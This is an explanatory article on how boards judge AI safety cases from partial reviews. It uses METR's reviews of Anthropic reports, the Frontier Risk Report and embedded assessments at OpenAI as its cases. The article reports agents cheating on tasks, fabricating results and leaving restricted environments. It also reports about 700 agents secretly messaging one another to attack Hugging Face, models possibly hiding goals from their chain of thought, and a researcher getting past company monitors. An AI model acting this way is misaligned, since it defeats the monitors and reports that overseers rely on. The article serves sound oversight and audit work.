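# How boards obtain assurance over AI safety cases from partial audit evidence

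## What is a board relying on when it accepts an AI safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have written safety cases for decades, and developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models now write them too. A safety case usually comes before a decision, such as whether to continue a training run, let staff use a new model or release it to the public. A company's board (its directors, or the committee or trust they put in charge of safety oversight) seldom has the time or technical training to check the argument, so it relies on reviewers, inside or outside the company, who did not write the case. Those reviewers read only part of the evidence. What a board can conclude from their work depends first on what the case contains.

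### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives that the system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence that the arguments are true, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which all this holds. The burden of proof lies with the developer, because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. A record of good practice is not enough. Even a developer that has run every test in its own safety policy must still explain why passing those tests makes the risk acceptable.

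This example, including its figures, is invented to show how the parts fit together. A developer lets AI agents work inside the company. These are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for instance by editing code and running commands. The developer wants its board to accept that the company monitors these agents adequately.

| Part | The monitoring case |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | For the next quarter, staff will catch any serious unauthorised action by an internal agent in time to prevent serious harm. |
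| Claim 1 | The company logs every session in which an agent can use tools, and neither staff nor agents can alter the logs. |
| Claim 2 | An automated monitor that reads the logs flags at least 95% of serious unauthorised actions. |
| Claim 3 | An engineer looks at every urgent alert within 30 minutes and can stop the agent. |
| Evidence | 400,000 session logs from the past quarter; an inventory of the systems that run agents; a test in which staff planted 200 bad sessions and the monitor flagged 192; response times for 1,500 urgent alerts. |
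| Assumptions | The planted sessions resemble real misbehaviour; agents do not hide what they are doing from the monitor; agents keep the same tools and permissions all quarter. |

The conclusion needs all three claims. A monitor can't catch problems in sessions that never reach the logs, and even a perfect monitor is of little use if nobody answers its alerts. The items of evidence also can't substitute for one another. The 400,000 logs can't show that logging is complete, because a missing session leaves no log. Only the inventory, compared with the logging system machine by machine, provides evidence about that.

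OpenAI has made a claim close to the first one in the table. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company now monitors its frontier models across most deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. A reviewer would need to know how OpenAI established that the monitoring covers every such internal deployment.

A safety case also needs an argument connecting the evidence to each claim, and this is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases from the standpoint of safety engineering, points to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without reasoning to connect them. In the monitoring case, 192 catches out of 200 support the second claim only if the planted sessions resemble the real cases they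 stand in for, so a director who hears only that "the monitor caught 96%" has not heard the argument.

A safety case is also valid only while its assumptions hold. If the developer gives its agents access to the payroll system halfway through the quarter, the case no longer covers what they do. Feakins and colleagues stress that in established practice, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. They object that AI developers have tended to argue backwards from tests at deployment, and they warn of "paper safety", the confirmatory paperwork that results when engineers write a case badly. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, and that critics accuse them of creating false assurance, though most practitioners consider them effective. The existence of a safety case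 therefore gives a board little assurance on its own.

### Where evidence drops out

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages: the developer produces the safety case, an internal or external party reviews it, and the decision-makers receive it. Inside a company, the case goes through more steps, and some material is lost at each one.

The earliest losses of evidence happen before anyone starts writing the safety case. If a researcher runs a batch of agents on a machine that isn't connected to the logging system, those sessions leave no record. OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage for agent transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such storage protects logs from later editing, but it can't recover sessions that were never logged.

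Next, engineers turn the raw material into results. The monitor missed eight of the 200 planted sessions, which gives a catch rate of 96%. Those eight may have nothing in common, or the agent may have sent data out through an approved tool in all of them, in which case the monitor has a gap that an agent could exploit every time. The catch rate is the same in both cases. The engineers may also have run two earlier versions of the test with worse results and, for legitimate reasons, reported only the third. The people writing the safety case may never hear of the other two.

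Management then usually reads a summary of the case, which tends to reduce doubts that engineers would voice informally to a sentence about residual risk. OpenAI has proposed countering this with a dissent report, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A second team member looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the vetoes but would also give them to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all.

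The reviewer gets the case and whatever supporting material the company agrees to share. In the example, she reads the test report, interviews two engineers and examines 500 of the 400,000 sessions, or one in 800. She writes a 30-page report, but the board committee receives only four pages, with the sentence "internal agents are adequately monitored" near the top.

Besides the reviewer's competence, the board relies on the engineers to have recorded what happened, on the authors to have chosen their results fairly, and on management to have passed the dissent upwards. Access to the full safety case helps somewhat, but directors who read all of it still see only what its authors selected. 卜 writes that under OpenAI's guidelines, the safety case is open to internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, and auditors get enough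 access to verify it.

### Why reviewers do not read everything

The most obvious reason is volume. If a reviewer needed five minutes per session, the 400,000 logs in the example would take more than 33,000 hours, or some 16 to 20 years of full-time work for one person. Three outside researchers faced the same difficulty when they investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Delegating in this way increases the number of items examined but lowers the detection rate, the chance that whoever examines a flawed item notices the flaw.

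Companies also hold material back, often for defensible reasons. A full description of a monitor would show how to evade it, and training methods are trade secrets. Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deceptive behaviour, is one of four outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November. It accepted terms that, according to Mother Jones, let OpenAI withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* also lists legal constraints among the limits that OpenAI places on assessors' access.

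Legal privilege tends to cover the documents a reviewer would most like to read. When something goes wrong, a company's lawyers may commission the analysis of what happened, and if the company shows that analysis to an outsider, it risks losing the right to keep it out of court. California sued OpenAI in November, for example, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A developer facing such a suit has a strong incentive to let its lawyers hold the incident file.

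Few people can do the work. For incident investigations alone, OpenAI wants assessors who know cyber forensics, the analysis of models' reasoning traces and investigative technique, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). The models under review also change quickly. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over poor results on alignment tests less than a month after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Apollo's engagement runs for four months, so a reviewer on that timetable could finish studying a model after the company has replaced it.

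### A sample, a restricted scope and a redacted report

All these obstacles lead to "partial" reviews, but the word covers three situations, and a board should draw different conclusions from each.

Suppose the reviewer of the monitoring case draws her 500 sessions at random from the population, meaning all 400,000 sessions about which she wants a conclusion. Because she knows the size of the population and every session had the same chance of selection, she can use the sample to calculate what she can conclude about the sessions she did not open. If that conclusion is too weak for the decision, she can draw more sessions.

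Now suppose the company withholds 30,000 sessions that its security team ran, because they reveal how its defences work. The audit then has a restricted scope. Even if the auditor read all of the other 370,000 sessions, she would have no direct evidence about the withheld ones and no grounds to assume they are similar. They may well differ, because agents that work for a security team probably hold wider permissions than most. To close this gap, either the company must grant access or somebody must find another kind of evidence.

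Redaction happens after the reviewer has seen the material and formed a view of it, when someone removes information before a particular audience reads the report. Readers still receive the reviewer's judgement but lack the information to check it. A board can often fix this more easily than a restricted scope, by having one director read the unredacted version.

One review can suffer from all three. Apollo's terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, provide for at least two of them. The review covers four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo can publish information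 from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A reader who knows these terms can at least distinguish questions that Apollo could not examine from answers that OpenAI asked it to cut.

### What now brings reviewers in

Until recently a developer invited outside reviewers when it chose to. Several instruments now push in the same direction, with very different force.

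The broadest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways.
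2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same question.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer places the board at the end of the chain and requires it to act on what it receives. The Accord gives much less detail about what the board should receive. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to work out standards in regular meetings. The four clauses also don't specify how much evidence the auditor must examine, how often, or how strong a conclusion the auditor must reach.

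A monitor that flags everything its designers built it to flag is "operating as intended", even if agents have found a route the designers never thought of. In the invented example, an auditor could therefore truthfully give the monitoring a clean report under the third layer even though the safety case's conclusion was false.

Illinois Senate Bill 315 provides for an annual audit, but a developer can release several generations of models in a year. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The second exception lets a company lawfully go without outside review when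 expertise is scarce. Both exceptions also concern evaluation of a model, whereas much of the monitoring case is about logs, staff and response times.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, goes furthest towards safety cases as such. The company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward.) The documentation should cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover only training, as The Indian Express points out,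 so they would not apply to the invented developer's case, which is about agents working inside the company.

OpenAI has since widened the practice. By its November post, it was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. According to the post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so it is unclear which determinations directors see. ITPro reports that in the same week OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo and three other assessors, some of whom will work inside the company, and tied the agreements to its commitments under the Accord.

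According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027, which may lead to common rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would centre on whether people can still monitor the models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

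## How much evidence have reviewers of written AI safety cases seen?

Most of what the public knows about this comes from one organisation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophes by acting autonomously. Between October 2025 and May 2026 it published reviews of three documents in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that a particular risk from its models was very low. Each time, METR also set out what Anthropic had shown it and how much control Anthropic had over publication. (Outsiders have also reviewed a safety case by Google DeepMind, which comes up later in connection with choosing which claims to check.)

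METR's earlier work with developers was much more limited. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, and it described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic went through nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. It also made three general claims about Opus 4: that the model is unreliable on long, complex tasks, that it can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it is unlikely to have dangerous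 goals that persist from one interaction to the next. In *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside commentator welcomed the report as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. METR received the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also received sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend) and the internal evidence behind a ruling that the model fell below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR's staff could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

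METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it expected its analysis to depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that nobody had penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering or acting. Anthropic had to confirm or decline to confirm each assumption and explain why. METR asked for the document to be open to Anthropic's employees, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

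METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account didn't differ substantially from Anthropic's answers. This is some evidence that the checklist wasn't fabricated, but a single employee is unlikely to have first-hand knowledge of all ten subjects.

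Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its chain of thought a less reliable guide to what it is doing. The second general claim depends on the chain of thought being reliable. METR followed up in only five areas, so similar mistakes could remain in answers that nobody questioned.

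METR took other points on trust. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from an earlier model, so experience with that model was relevant. Anthropic supported this with estimates of the growth in "effective compute", the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR could not directly verify those estimates. It also had only Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a breach of the company's safety policy relating to sabotage. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors itself, but dropped the idea because the misbehaviour in its own dataset didn't match what the monitors were meant to detect.

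METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review had listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the points. By "significant" METR meant that an issue created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion. The three were:

- A model might keep misaligned goals out of its chain of thought by habit, without any elaborate deception, so the second claim would not rule this out.
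- Opus 4 might recognise a test as a test without reasoning about it in words, and behave better than usual. Anthropic had overstated how far it could exclude this.
- For some of the nine routes to catastrophe, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the sabotage. If the company took no precautions, corrupting training data might not be hard.

METR also gave little weight to some of the evidence. Anthropic had cited the model's susceptibility to prompts that trick it into misbehaving as a sign of limited competence, but METR thought the two were largely unrelated. In other experiments, auditors had found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR thought those flaws were so obvious that finding them showed little about whether the auditors would catch subtle ones.

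### The Opus 4.6 review of March 2026

The second review went faster. Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and received METR's draft two weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public; another draft by the internal Stress-Testing team; and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR does not mention a checklist or employee interviews in its account of this review, but it had its own measurements of the model's abilities, made for other purposes.

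Some of the answers changed METR's assessment. Anthropic had scanned automatically for training exercises that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR in private correspondence that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the exercises, and that people had done a basic check of those and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of such sabotage than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A director who hears that a company found and fixed a mistake has reason to draw both inferences.

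METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it said it was "uncertain" about one of the four general claims supporting that conclusion, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It had two main objections.

One concerned the sensitivity of those tests. Many used artificial scenarios that METR expected the model to recognise, and there was evidence of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring the models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and cheating-detection methods for the two models.

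METR also saw very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR later examined the survey's weaknesses in more detail.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record was reasonable evidence for a reviewer writing in March, but a board deciding whether to release a model can't have it, because the model has not yet been in public use.

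Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from the second version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR (2026) still recommends the first version to readers, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. A board has a similar reason to ask for both the original and the corrected company report. The corrected report is the better guide to the risk, but the board needs the original to judge how good the company's own work was before an outsider read it.

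### The automated research review of May 2026

The third review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic based this judgement primarily on the same survey of 16 employees.

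This time METR received a non-public supplement with the survey's questions, details of the follow-up with respondents, an internal review, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress. With the questions in hand, it could see problems that the summary of the results had hidden. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several:

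- The key question was whether modest improvements to the tools around Opus 4.6 could turn it into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 2% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's title and opening line told employees that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
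- Five of the 16 initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to those five, which could have nudged them towards more reassuring answers. METR had no reason to think there was strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.
- Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

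The argument around the survey also had gaps. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, but gave no explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this was likely correct but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic also considered only full automation, but progress might speed up enough to create the same danger if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the research direction.

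METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish the report's conclusion, and that it would likely have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because its own evaluations pointed to a low risk and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. A one-line summary telling a board that the external reviewer agreed with management would have been accurate, but it would have omitted that the reviewer found management's case insufficient. The summary would also have been going out of date, because Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

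### How METR judges redactions

Anthropic gives two grounds for removing text from its public reports. The text might directly increase the risk of misuse, or it might reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit doesn't justify. METR read the removed passages in both sabotage reports and judged them on four criteria:

1. **Scope.** What kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
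2. **Justification.** Does METR agree with the reasons the company gives in public?
3. **Balance.** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. **Materiality.** Does any of the removed text bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

In the pilot, the redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR valued the marking because it could then attest that nothing else was missing from the text. It considered only two kinds of redacted material important to its assessment, the effective compute estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic followed METR's advice to describe the withheld material in the public version. METR could not verify the compute estimates, so it relied on Anthropic for them, and the public relies on METR.

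In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic attributed four of its five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR accepted all five redactions, with small reservations. It would have added operational security to the stated reason for the fifth, and it thought Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside.

The criteria cover only text that a company writes into its report and then removes, not information it never included. In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR things about Opus 4.6 that do not appear in the report, and METR did not assess whether they should. The section on automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic only summarised, but it contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. A reviewer can therefore find the redactions reasonable even if the report has large omissions.

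### The Frontier Risk Report

For its next project, METR wrote the risk assessment itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

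METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They did not have the means to make it robust enough to survive a determined effort to shut it down, though METR expected this to change substantially within months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by leaving a restricted test environment or fabricating results. METR was not aware of any case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

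METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, lists the evidence behind these findings. Sorted by how METR obtained it, it looks roughly like this:

| Question | Tested by METR | Read by METR | Supplied or stated by the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could agents do? | Six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges | Public information on how AI performs in real work | How they use agents internally |
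| Would agents attempt harm? | Cheating in METR's own tasks and evaluations | Incidents in public reports; results of the companies' own experiments | Incidents disclosed privately; the incentives in their training |
| Would safeguards stop them? | How well models perform without written reasoning; an attempt by a METR researcher to get past one company's monitors | Technical reports published with the models, and other research | How the models are built; how monitoring works; statements about how they trained the models' reasoning |

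The first row has the strongest independent evidence because METR could run the models itself. The third row depends much more on the companies. METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, which makes it likely that monitoring their reasoning will work. This finding is supported by METR's own tests of the models without written reasoning, and by facts about the models' architecture that came from the developers. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which don't rule out unintended pressure. Anthropic's first checklist answer in the pilot, on the same subject, had needed correcting.

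METR had direct evidence from only one company about how well the monitors withstand attack. One of its researchers had spent some weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the monitors and succeeded with modest effort, though METR judged that this would be very hard for the models of the time. An Anthropic employee had started that project separately. For the other companies, METR had descriptions of the monitoring and of what it had caught. These are useful evidence that the systems exist and sometimes work, but weaker evidence about what they miss.

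### Access that companies can withdraw

METR's formal independence grew over these four projects. In the pilot, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication to protect confidential information, and changed nothing. For the two 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general veto over publication, but did not use it. In the Frontier Risk Report, the companies had no right to approve the public text. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits and additions in response to their comments.

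Supporters of this approach can cite METR's view that the Frontier Risk Report is more rigorous than any earlier outside study of how AI development could lead to catastrophe, but METR is an interested party. The corrections are better evidence that the access was useful. METR learned by asking that Anthropic's first account of chain-of-thought pressure was wrong, that its scan had skipped 4% of the exercises, and that one survey respondent hadn't answered. Outsiders could not have learned any of this from what Anthropic had published.

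METR says it did not design the project to provide robust accountability. The companies could stop answering at any time. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also withdraw for any reason, and readers would never have known that it had taken part. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged these changes only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it concedes was subjective, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

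METR also says that its need for good working relationships affected its own choices. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It still stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the published summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, so any dependence is not directly financial, but companies provide the access and computing credits it uses.

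Removing the companies' veto was also a limited gain, because any company could have dropped out of the Frontier Risk Report without the public knowing, even though none could block its publication. Under the 2026 review terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication, but METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so the public could have noticed if it never appeared.

METR's dependence on the companies' goodwill does little to distort a benchmark score once METR has the model, but it can affect which companies take part, which questions METR presses and what it publishes. METR had reasons to soften its criticism, so the criticism it did publish, such as its verdict on the automated research section, deserves full weight. A lack of criticism in the public report is harder to interpret, because METR may have looked for weaknesses at a company and found none, or it may have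 seen something that the company removed. Directors of the four companies are better placed than the public here, since they can ask management for METR's private report on their own company.

More access has not removed the problem. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another exercise for August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying about this investigation that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions.

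A reviewer invited by management has to stay on good terms with the people whose argument it is checking. A body responsible for oversight could commission the review instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, can request an external review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust had not done so.

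## Do reviewers placed inside the company see more?

In the reviews described so far, METR worked mostly from reports, written answers and models that the companies gave it. In an embedded assessment, reviewers work inside the developer, usually at its offices, and examine its systems directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines this as independent evaluation with employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. "Employee-like" means roughly the access a developer gives its senior alignment researchers or its own staff who assess similar risks. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

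In the invented monitoring case, a reviewer who works from documents gets an inventory of the machines that run agents and a statement that all of them feed the logging system. An embedded reviewer can pick a machine, start an agent on it and look for the session in the logs. If the session is missing, she can ask the engineer who set up the machine whether there are others like it and check those too, without having to know in advance which document to request.

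There have been only a few trials. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitors and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August for a similar test. They also found new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These results are the best evidence so far that reviewers see more from the inside. The companies' own engineers had missed the vulnerabilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could have found them from a written description of the monitors.

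### The terms that decide how much reviewers see

A company can call reviewers "embedded" and still show them very little, so the terms of their access matter more than the label. Charnock and colleagues would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. They chose these subjects because all three are central to the risks of using AI inside the company and hard to examine from outside.

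Access covers infrastructure (such as monitors, training environments and unreleased models), people and documents. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer give reviewers any additional information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell them the reason. In the document reviews, by contrast, METR could ask questions, but Anthropic could decline to answer them.

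An assessment can have a fixed length, a flexible one or no end date. It can take place when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, and regard periodic reviews of flexible length as a stopgap. A fixed period is the easiest to plan, but it ends on the agreed date even if the reviewers have just found something alarming.

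The two sides should also settle security rules, legal protections and the reviewers' independence in advance. Developers reasonably worry that a reviewer who spends months in the office will come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, and may find misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the reviewers, limiting what they can take off site and imposing a cooling-off period before they can work for a competitor.

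Disclosure can range from none to a detailed report. Under one proposal, reviewers would report in detail at least every quarter, including their evidence, its limitations and any recommendations that the company has not acted on. The developer would have a narrow right to redact, and the reviewers would say whether the redactions affect their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board.

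The terms of the summer test at OpenAI let the two researchers see much more than the public did. They had what METR and Redwood called "a deep level of access" to internal infrastructure, including code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used its devices, which never left the building. They gave the company a 61-page report. According to CNA, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI's directors could ask for the full report.

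### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

While that test was under way, OpenAI brought in a second team to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. During a cybersecurity test, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the platform. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how the investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, found this out.

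Their 29 July agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July. Those dates left out the agents' use of similar message boards in training since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

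The agreement also excluded questions about whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were any good. The team could tell a board a lot about what had happened that week, but not whether the safeguards were adequate, which a safety case for internal agents has to show.

The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the team could read what the model had done but could not test what it would do under other conditions. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

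The team also could not get data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. It had to ask for datasets, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. The team originally had two days on site. On the first two visits it worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and provided 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these. They write that the two return visits substantially deepened their understanding, and that they expanded and revised the report each time.

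The investigators also checked how complete the larger set was. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, so they held a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Few claims of completeness in this field are based on a measurement. The investigators could measure it here because the message board was a second record of the same events.

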